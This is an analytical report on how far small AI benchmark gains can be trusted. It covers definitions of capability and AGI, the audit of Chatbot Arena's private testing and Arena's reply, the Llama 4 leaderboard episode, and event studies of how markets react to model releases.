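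Someone assessing a model's dangers wants to know the most it can do when people work hard to get results from it, with better prompts, better tools and many attempts. If this is what capability means, one success shows that the model can do the task, but a hundred failures may show only that nobody has found the right way to ask. Bean and colleagues cite a test in which the best results came from answers the model rarely gave, so it could do the tasks but was unlikely to on an ordinary attempt. A one-point gain raises the proven minimum by a point, but it doesn't show that the old model had a lower limit unless the testers put the same effort into both. Since a change of harness has moved a single model's score by as much as 11 or 15 points, a little more work on the old model could easily have produced the extra point.

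Capability can also mean a trait that explains results across many tests. In an example from *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), we expect a colleague who reasons well to do so both in mathematics and in complicated legal cases. The paper describes rival ways to justify the claim that a model has such a trait. One is to work out how the trait should relate to other measurements and check whether it does. Another is Kane's approach, which requires evidence for each step from the score to the conclusion. Both require more than a benchmark without errors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that contamination and wrong answer keys make a benchmark unreliable, but that we ultimately want a reliable estimate of the capability.

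A one-point gain on one test is very weak evidence that a trait has improved, because many explanations fit it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the example of a model that does well on legal questions. It may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at answering questions when the relevant text is in front of it. Both descriptions fit every answer on the test, but they lead to different predictions when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding and comparing current sources. Adding more questions of the same kind would not settle which is right. If scores also rose on reasoning tests with other formats and subjects, the case for a general improvement would be much stronger, which is one reason to combine many benchmarks in an index.

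Buyers mostly care about how useful a model is in a job, and a benchmark point has no fixed value by that measure. A one-point gain may do nothing for a law firm that has to check every line anyway, but it may help a firm a lot if it lets them drop a check. The benefit also depends on the product built on the model, the person who reviews its output, and the consequences of the mistakes that person misses. Reynolds argues that good evidence for each step from score to benefit doesn't guarantee the conclusion, because the studies may concern different systems or different work. For example, companies advertised legal research tools as free of invented answers because the tools look up real documents, but a later evaluation found invented answers in more than 17% of queries.

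Much of the excess weight given to small gains comes from switching between these meanings of "capability". The headline of a launch announcement is usually about a trait or a job, while the table below it reports performance on particular tests.

### Attempts to define general intelligence

Some claims go further and treat a higher score as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Definitions of AGI vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes it as a family of related concepts and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when it will arrive to differing definitions. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but leaves open which work counts and how much of it is "most".

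*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes a scale that rates a system on how well it performs and on whether it is narrow or general. There are five levels of performance: emerging (about equal to an unskilled person), competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), expert (the 90th), virtuoso (the 99th) and superhuman (better than everyone). Morris and colleagues rated the large multimodal models of the time "emerging AGI", according to DeepLearning.AI's article *AGI Defined*.

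In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality is a matter of degree, and propose five levels for it as well. A more practical problem is that the scale has no test. Baack and colleagues ask who the "skilled adults" are and on how many tasks a system has to match them. MMMU and MMLU-Pro, two popular benchmarks of exam-style questions, nevertheless cite the expert level as the goal they help to track. A developer can therefore present an extra point on MMLU-Pro as progress towards AGI, although nobody has worked out what score would correspond to any of the levels.

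DeepMind returned to the problem of measurement in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. They propose to measure these in three stages:

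1. Give the AI system many private, independently checked tasks for each faculty, in varied formats.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. Work out what share of the people the system beats on each faculty, and report all ten results as a profile.

This deals with several of the faults that Bean and colleagues found, such as reliance on a single format. But Burnell and colleagues published profiles only for imaginary systems. They acknowledge large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the announcement by Burnell and Kelly (2026), came with a public contest to build the missing tests.

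They also leave open the difficult question of what a test measures when the system can use tools. They want to test the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use. But if a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the score measures how well it searches. They require at least that the people in the comparison get the same tools, which makes the comparison fair but still doesn't test memory.

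*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its ten components from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each component is worth 10 points, and 100 points is AGI.

| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
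|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The rise of 30 points in about two years is much too large to be noise, but the scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. A third of the increase came from sight and hearing, on which GPT-4 had scored zero. The score for storing new long-term memories stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that holding huge amounts of text in working memory can hide this gap, but doing so takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

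A single point on this scale can mean very different things. Speed consists of ten abilities worth a point each, so a model would gain as much from reacting faster to a colour as from learning half the history it is required to know. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that equal weights are only one reasonable choice and that the total can mislead, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the profile along with the total. Graders also have some freedom because the definition lists tasks for people to try instead of providing a fixed dataset, so two careful graders could differ by several points on the same model.

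The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proved new theorems would score no higher there. The total could stay the same while AI advanced quickly in science. Hendrycks and colleagues list scores for only these two models on the project's website, so the scores don't yet cover progress since GPT-5.

It is also unclear how well tests made for people work on machines. Repeating a list of digits is a fair test of working memory in people because people find it hard, but any computer can store digits perfectly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues' definition with setting a precise standard of comparison and drawing on a long tradition of test design. It objects that they don't say whether a system only has to perform when prompted or must also act on its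 own.

The two lists of ten both cover perception, memory and reasoning, but some improvements would count under only one of them. A model that became better at judging its own uncertainty would gain in metacognition on DeepMind's list, but Hendrycks and colleagues have no such component. A model that read faster would gain a point or so under Hendrycks and colleagues' "speed", which DeepMind treats separately from its ten faculties.

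### Loose measures that predict something

A field can arguably make progress without settling any of these definitions, provided that its measures predict something people care about. Human intelligence testing is a precedent. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that researchers still dispute whether *g* is a real mental capacity or a summary of overlapping skills. Still, *g* predicts job performance, education and health. Reynolds similarly argues that we can test whether an AI model's scores on one set of tasks predict its results on another without deciding what "reasoning" is or whether the model has it.

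This is a good answer to anyone who wants perfect definitions first, but it requires evidence that scores are predictive, and most benchmarks have little. Only 31.2% of the papers in Bean's review compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Burnell and colleagues say researchers have yet to show how their ten faculties relate to practical work. Krakauer adds that developers optimise their models for known benchmarks, a feedback loop that human testing lacks, so a score that predicted well last year may not next year.

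Even a test that predicts well may not help to distinguish models with similar scores. Suppose that, for models scoring between 30% and 90%, each extra point corresponds on average to one more office task in a hundred done properly, but that models with the same score typically differ by five tasks in a hundred. The test would be an excellent guide to choosing between a model at 40% and one at 80%, but almost useless for choosing between models at 79% and 80%.

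## Company records and leaderboard audits: how incentives shape the scores that are published

A benchmark ranks a model that scores 80% above one that scores 79%, even when the difference is too small to be reliable, and developers have good reasons to care which model comes first. The best-known ranking is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which scores models by users' votes. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) says that people now use these scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely quote their Arena rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026).

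### What a small gain is worth to a developer

Suppose that reporters and customers notice only the model in first place. Two equally good models take a 500-task benchmark, and the gap between their scores has a standard error of 1.4 points due to luck, as in the earlier example. Each has an even chance of coming first. If one developer improves its model by 0.8 points, its chance rises to 72%. The same improvement to a model 5 points behind the leader raises its chance of overtaking the leader from about 0.02% to 0.13%. The increase in the first developer's chance is more than 180 times as large.

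The developer also gets the same reward whether the 0.8 points came from building a better model, tuning the harness to the benchmark, or testing several versions and publishing the best.

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure and reward only some of them. A simplified version fits an AI developer. Let *x* be the extra work it does on whatever benchmarks score, beyond what it would have done anyway, and let *y* be the extra work on everything else, such as reliability in long conversations. Attention pays α for each unit of *x* and nothing for *y*. The developer's payoff is

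$$\alpha x - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2 + kxy\right)$$

where the bracket is the cost of the work and *k* says how far the two kinds compete for the same staff and computers. Setting both derivatives to zero gives the best choice:

$$x = \frac{\alpha}{1-k^2}, \qquad y = \frac{-k\alpha}{1-k^2}$$

With α = 3 and *k* = ½, the developer does four more units of scored work and two fewer units of unscored work. If customers value a unit of unscored work more than twice as much as a unit of scored work, they end up worse off, even if nobody cheats.

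The result depends on the sign of *k*, which is negative when scored work makes the unscored work easier, as developing a better training method probably does. At *k* = −½, the same reward produces four more units of scored work and two more units of unscored work. This may partly explain why ten years of competition on ImageNet did so little damage. Tuning a harness to the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified doesn't make the unscored work easier.

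Holmström and Milgrom advised employers to weaken the reward for the measured task when other important work can't be measured, which is one explanation for fixed salaries. In AI, no single employer can follow this advice, because customers, journalists and investors together set the reward.

### The private tests on Chatbot Arena

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns these contests, which it calls battles, into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for rating players who have not all met one another. On Arena's scale, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

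$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where *R* is a model's score. A lead of 10 points means that voters prefer the leader 51.4% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the leaderboard using records of two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. They say they began the study because they were dissatisfied with how rarely one of those models appeared in battles.

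Arena leaves battles involving private models out of the data it releases, so the researchers collected 5,800 battles themselves between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. By this count, Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and Google tested 10. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard. The researchers found none from university laboratories. The counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its maker, and Meta's was likely to be high because the period included its preparations for a launch.

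Arena showed each developer its private scores and did not require it to publish them. A developer could therefore test many versions, release only the highest scorer, and benefit from the winner's curse. Singh and colleagues simulated this with versions whose true scores centred on 1,200. A summary in their paper puts the gain at about 100 points for the best of 10 versions, but the description of the simulation puts it at about 50 points for the best of 20. These figures can't both be right, because testing more versions should produce a larger gain. The higher figure is probably left over from an earlier draft, whose simulation Arena had criticised.

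They also tested this on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they entered the same small Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. That gap could easily be due to chance, because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, and two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart roughly a quarter of the time. They then entered two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different benchmarks. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Chance is a less likely explanation for this 38-point gap, but they were comparing the highest and lowest scores they obtained, so it probably exaggerates what a typical developer would gain.

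The 27 tests are well documented, but what Meta did with the results is not. Singh and colleagues never saw the private scores, so they can't say whether Meta published its highest scorer. They infer from how quickly first place changed hands that other companies had long done the same. A Google model took the lead on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model took first place the next day. Building a new model takes more than a week, so Google must have had more than one ready, though it could have planned both releases anyway.

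### Training on the voters' questions

Private testing also gives the developer data. A company that runs its own model on Arena receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of the rules, it could also get up to 20% of the votes on an unreleased model. A company receives more data if it enters more versions and Arena shows them more often. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

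The data was divided very unequally. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of it and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the small company Reka appeared in more than 3.3%.

Old prompts help predict new ones because visitors repeat themselves. About 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain by training on such data, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each copy's training was the same length, but Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of it. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with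 GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, fell slightly. In the incentive model, *k* was close to zero or a little above it. This effort used only three training runs and no tuning, and a large company could do much more. But MMLU is a narrow check on "everything else". A model that has learned to write answers people like may be more useful to them without knowing any more facts.

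The audit's last complaint concerns retired models. Arena listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that it had almost stopped showing, including 80% of the proprietary models and nearly 90% of the open ones. Bradley–Terry scores assume that the conditions of comparison stay the same, but the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5% between April 2023 and January 2025. If a model is good at Russian but was retired before the Russian prompts were added, its score is too low, and the scores of the models it was compared with are also off. In a simulation with four models, retiring one of them halfway through changed the final order. The simulation used win rates chosen to differ sharply between tasks, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how large it was on the real leaderboard.

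### Arena's reply

LMArena answered within days with *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which objects most strongly to the simulation. It points out that the original version drew numbers from a bell curve and reported the largest, so the result depended on how wide a curve the researchers had picked. A companion document, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed up real differences in quality between versions of a model with luck in the votes. It argues that finding the best version is part of a benchmark's job, and that only the luck is a bias, which shrinks as votes come in. In LMArena's own simulation, testing 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points.

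That figure is believable. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of roughly 6 points, and the best of 50 equal scores is on average 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points, too high. So Arena is right that luck alone adds far less than 100 points. But in the part of the table where Cohere ran its test, four models fell within a 17-point gap, so even 11 points could move a model up two or three places. The advantage lasts only until new votes replace the early ones, but launch week is when people look at the leaderboard.

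LMArena goes too far in saying that any larger boost must come from substantial improvements to the model. A version can win more votes by writing longer, friendlier answers, and its score will stay higher however many new votes are collected, even if it is no better at mathematics or coding.

LMArena correctly says that the two identical models' scores were within the margin of error. The researchers' point still holds, because a developer that can discard the lower of two scores benefits even when they differ only by chance.

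On favouritism, the reply says that every developer may submit as many versions as capacity allows, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more. It adds that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also denies that the policy was secret, because rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promises that a future version of the rules will "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants. A small laboratory that read the rules in 2024 could easily have missed that this was allowed.

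The dispute over data shares is mostly about which models count as open. LMArena objects to the paper's claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data and puts the figure at 40.9%. The 8.8% figure excludes models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download but whose training data is private. Adding the paper's own figure for those models brings the total to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

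The reply is also correct that the training experiment used ArenaHard and an AI judge, not Arena and human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models in general, and it may be lower for a model trained on exactly this kind of prompt. The doubled win rate is good evidence that such training helps with Arena's questions, but weaker evidence of how many places the model would gain with Arena's voters.

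### What changed in the rules

The audit ended with five recommendations. By October 2026 Arena had fully adopted one of them, judging by its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation of Singh and colleagues | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Developers get private scores and may withdraw a version |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only "subject to our system's constraints" |
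| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show models in battles according to how uncertain their scores are | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list |

Arena made other changes to address the same problems. If a developer tested a model privately before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. The 2025 reply had promised this only for developers that tested more than ten versions at once. A developer can also get a preliminary score up to two weeks before a model is publicly available outside Arena, but it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

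Arena has continued to change its rules. The April version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed extra battles for new and leading models and let developers choose the standing instructions that a public model received. The October version omits both statements. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also records changes to the scoring, such as one on 12 October 2026 that had an AI judge decide which failed commands were an agent's own fault.

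Marking scores as preliminary is a good remedy for luck in the votes, but it does not stop a company from testing thirty model personalities on the public and keeping the most popular one. Arena does not regard that practice as a problem.

### Llama 4: the ranked model and the released one

Huang and Palazzolo report in *Llama 4's Rocky Debut* that Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April 2025, after snags had delayed them slightly. In the launch statement, which Willison reproduces, Meta said Maverick had the best performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

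Developers who downloaded Maverick found that it did not behave like the model on the leaderboard. Meta had labelled the ranked model "Llama 4 Maverick optimized for conversationality", according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of its battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

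LMArena's style control, a statistical adjustment, estimates how models would rank if all answers had similar length and formatting. With this adjustment, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth. Either the two versions differed in more than length and formatting, or voters responded to things the adjustment doesn't cover, such as a chatty tone.

Many models had nearly the same score, so Maverick's fall of thirty places overstates how much worse it did. The Decoder notes that the same ranking put the older Qwen 2.5 ahead of Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, anyone who downloaded Maverick after reading that it ranked second in the world got a different model from the one that earned that rank.

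Meta had disclosed the substitution to the extent that its launch statement included the words "experimental chat version". LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, and that Meta's interpretation of the policy did not match what LMArena expects from developers (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena did not accuse Meta of breaking a rule, and its current requirement that a model scored before its public release be identical to the released one came later.

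People also accused Meta of training on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that", and blamed uneven quality on services that had not yet set the models up properly. No evidence has emerged to contradict his denial. At least one early score was unfairly low. The testing company Artificial Analysis had been rejecting answers in the form "The best answer is A", and when it began to accept them, Scout's score on its index rose from 36 to 43.

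Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times on leaving the company that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

LeCun's remark is rare testimony about motive from a senior insider. But he was leaving after a quarrel over the company's direction and had had almost nothing to do with its language models since the first Llama, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* points out. The use of different models for different tests was already public, and LeCun adds that the team did this to get better results. His remark does not support the separate accusation about test questions.

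### Who pays the evaluators

Arena started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became a company in April 2025, the month Llama 4 and the audit came out. In September it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI laboratories and other businesses a detailed analysis of how Arena's users judge their models. The Next Web reports that the service was earning at a rate of $30 million a year by December and $100 million a year by June 2026. Revenue depends on how much customers use the service each month, so these annual figures are projections and could fall quickly. Investors valued the company at nearly $2 billion in January 2026.

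Arena therefore takes money from companies that it ranks, though how much is unclear. The investment-research firm Sacra infers from how fast Arena grew that its early revenue came from a few leading laboratories and large enterprises. A smaller rival, Design Arena, has the same kind of customers. Sacra estimates Design Arena's revenue at $60 million a year, mostly from laboratories that pay for private evaluations, preference data and benchmark results on launch day.

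Laboratories pay Arena by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, while its five million voters work for free, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. A limit of three private versions per developer would probably reduce Arena's income. Arena already allowed unlimited versions before it had anything to sell, so income was not the original reason for having no limit, though it may make the rule harder to give up. There is no public evidence that a paying customer has received a better score.

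Arena's safeguards are fairly strong for public testing. Voters don't know which models they are judging, and only these anonymous votes count towards the official rankings, as Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* explains. The ranking software is open, and Arena releases part of the data so that outsiders can check its results. The company would also lose its main asset if people stopped trusting the leaderboard. The safeguards are weaker for private testing. In 2025 the released data left out private battles, so outsiders could not check the practice that caused the dispute. Under the current rules, Arena promises to release only "a fraction" of the data.

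OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems made by Epoch AI. Epoch AI did not disclose this until 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. Epoch AI said the next month that its contract had prevented an earlier announcement and that it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. The safeguards were a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them and a set of problems that Epoch AI held back for its own checks.

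In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the publicly released version of o3, which scored about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI had used a stronger harness, more computation or a different selection of problems, and the released model also differed from the one from December. Any of these could explain the gap without misuse of the problems. To its credit, Epoch AI published a score much lower than the one its funder had announced. But people who read the headline in December could not have known that OpenAI had access to most of the answers, even if they had seen the funding notice, because that access became public only in January.

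### Scores in launch posts and investor documents

A launch post can mislead readers even if every number in it is accurate. In early 2025 the researcher Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter (2025), who recounts this, concludes that OpenAI "gamed" the benchmark, but concedes that OpenAI could perhaps justify its changes to the setup. A different harness can account for a large gap. The mismatch is documented, but Reiter is inferring that OpenAI meant to mislead. Whatever the intent, readers can't tell which model is better from a launch table that compares a score from one setup with rivals' scores from another.

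Companies also choose which comparisons to make. When the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5 in February 2026, it said the model was approaching Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tests and had passed Gemini 3 Pro "on some benchmarks", Reuters reported. Any model roughly as good as its rivals will beat them on some benchmarks. Zhipu was by then a listed company, so investors as well as programmers were reading its statement.

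Ranks leave just as much room for flattering descriptions. Chang and Feng, in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion*, a report on the company's soaring share price, write that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.2, came second in June 2026 on Code Arena, Arena's leaderboard for building web pages, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GMT8 Press' *Global large model "New Three Musketeers" pattern* (2026) tells investors that the same model ranked first among "globally available" models. The qualifier presumably excludes Fable 5, which Anthropic does not offer in China. About six months earlier, an article on Webull, a share-trading platform, had opened its introduction to Zhipu's stock-market prospectus by telling investors that the company's latest model was "tied for number one" on Code Arena. Such a tie usually means that the votes showed no clear difference between the models, and a company can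 truthfully describe it as first place.

Analysts repeat these scores in their reports. PitchBook (2026), in a report on Anthropic before its stock-market listing, gives the company 9.0 for the durability of its competitive advantage, citing first that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. A gap of 10.6 points on 731 tasks is far too large to be luck, but it could come from the setup, since the same model lost 14 points on Pro when Cursor stopped it from looking up published fixes. PitchBook also calls Pro the benchmark "most correlated with real-world coding performance", but OpenAI estimated in July that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken.

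PitchBook then largely sets the benchmark aside. It argues that Anthropic's real protection is Claude Code, its coding product, which brings in $2.5 billion a year and which companies have built deeply into their workflows. It estimates that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to twelve months.

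## Market data: whether investors and buyers respond to small gains

PitchBook is only one firm of analysts, but share prices, bond yields and usage records show how investors and customers behave as a group. If investors give small gains too much weight, a company's shares should rise when its new model beats a rival's by a point, and then either the shares should fall back or customers should show little interest in the model. A lasting rise followed by growing sales would suggest that the investors were right.

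### How an event study works

Economists measure the reaction to news with an event study. They compare what a price did around the event with what it would probably have done anyway:

$$\text{abnormal return} = \text{actual return} - \text{expected return}$$

A return is the percentage change in the price over the days around the event (the window). If a chipmaker's shares normally move in line with the market but fall 6% in a week when the market falls 4%, the abnormal return is −2%.

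The method's weakness is that other news also moves prices. If the chipmaker also published poor sales figures that week, the calculation can't show how much of the −2% came from the new AI model. Averaging over many releases helps, because unrelated news is about as likely to raise prices as to lower them. It doesn't help if other news tends to coincide with releases, for instance because developers launch models in the same week as their rivals. A short window includes less other news, but it misses price changes caused by leaks before the launch or by investors who need a week to understand what was released.

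### Bond yields and Arena scores

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bonds. These bonds pay the same amount regardless of how AI companies perform, so their prices depend mainly on how much people value money in the future compared with money now. People who expect to be much richer or dead in 30 years have less reason to save, which should raise yields (the return from buying bonds at their current price). If AI only makes the future more uncertain, people may save more, which should lower yields.

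Andrews and Farboodi looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Bond yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that coincided with good news about progress, which Andrews and Farboodi defined as the median forecast date for general AI moving earlier on the forecasting site Metaculus.

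The fall in yields is surprising if investors expect AI to speed up growth. Investors may instead have lowered their estimate of growth or of the chance of an extreme outcome. Yields could also fall if the gains from AI go to wealthy people who buy bonds with them, or if AI improves the government's finances. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, from 2025, to 47 releases, 24 of closed models and 23 of open ones. In the 31 trading days around a release, the yield on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points if the model was closed and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points if it was open. With all 47 releases pooled, the effect was close to zero. This is more believable than the overall result in the first version, where the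 effects of releases in 2023 and 2024 added up to a fall of 1.5 points, a large change for yields that averaged about 4.25%.

Releases are so frequent that an average trading day falls inside about two windows. Björkegren therefore used a regression that divides each day's change among the overlapping windows, assuming that their effects add up. Björkegren also drew thousands of sets of random dates to see how often chance alone would produce such large movements. The fall after closed releases and the gap between open and closed models held up well in these tests, but the rise after open releases held up less well.

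Björkegren then divided the releases by Arena score instead. Models with above-median scores did not move yields in a consistently different way from those with below-median scores. How far a model's score was from the best score at the time of its release did not matter either.

This result gives no support to the idea that bond investors reward high scores, but it is very weak evidence about small gains. The split compares strong models with weak ones, which differ in score by far more than a point or two. The comparison could also have missed a substantial effect. The published p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.09 percentage points for the difference between two halves of the sample. The true difference would have to be about 0.25 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected, which is more than the average reaction to a closed release.

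Opposite reactions could also hide an effect. If better closed models lower yields by more, while better open models raise them by more, the two reactions cancel out in a pooled sample. Björkegren raises this possibility for the Metaculus forecasts, which also made no clear difference in the larger sample. However, the estimates that allow for it are extremely imprecise. Even a perfect study of government bonds could not show which company investors think is ahead.

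### Share prices around 65 releases

Share prices can show which companies investors expect to gain or lose from AI. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured weekly growth in AI use with records from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which customers send requests to more than 400 models. They measured how closely each company's share price moved with that growth, then compared the fifth of companies whose prices moved most closely with it to the fifth whose prices moved least closely with it or in the opposite direction.

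Across 29 releases by leading developers, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed shares in the least exposed by an average of 1.7% from the day of release to five trading days later. After an adjustment for known patterns in share returns, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep rising, the difference was 0.9% and only weakly significant. The reaction to 36 releases by other developers was smaller.

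Borri and colleagues sorted releases by company, not by score, so their results don't show that investors respond to the best models and ignore the rest. They counted any release on their list from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta or OpenAI as a frontier release, whether the model was a large advance or a small one, and a famous developer gets more attention for either. The most exposed companies also did better by 0.34% a week in weeks without frontier releases, so much of the difference had nothing to do with launches.

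### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese models coincided with much larger price movements. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, an analysis by an economist at Italy's central bank, compares them:

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 share index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
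| Nvidia (AI chips) | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu (Chinese AI developer) | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | no data | −17.1% |
| Tencent (Chinese technology group) | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Alibaba (Chinese technology group) | +2.9% | −0.7% |

DeepSeek R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science but far cheaper, at $2.19 per million tokens of output compared with $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on computing to train the underlying model, not counting earlier experiments, while an outside estimate for GPT-4 was $79 million. If AI this good needed so little computing, the world might need far fewer of Nvidia's chips than investors had assumed.

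The timing also suggests that benchmark scores alone did not cause the fall. DeepSeek published R1 and its scores on 20 January, but prices moved mainly between the 24th and the 27th, after outside analyses and figures on the model's adoption had begun to circulate.

Investors who sold because they expected demand for chips to shrink were wrong. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026, and use of the leading American developers' closed models grew nearly fortyfold. So the sell-off may well have been an overreaction, but investors were reacting to a claim about cost, not to a small gain in test scores, since R1 had no meaningful lead over o1.

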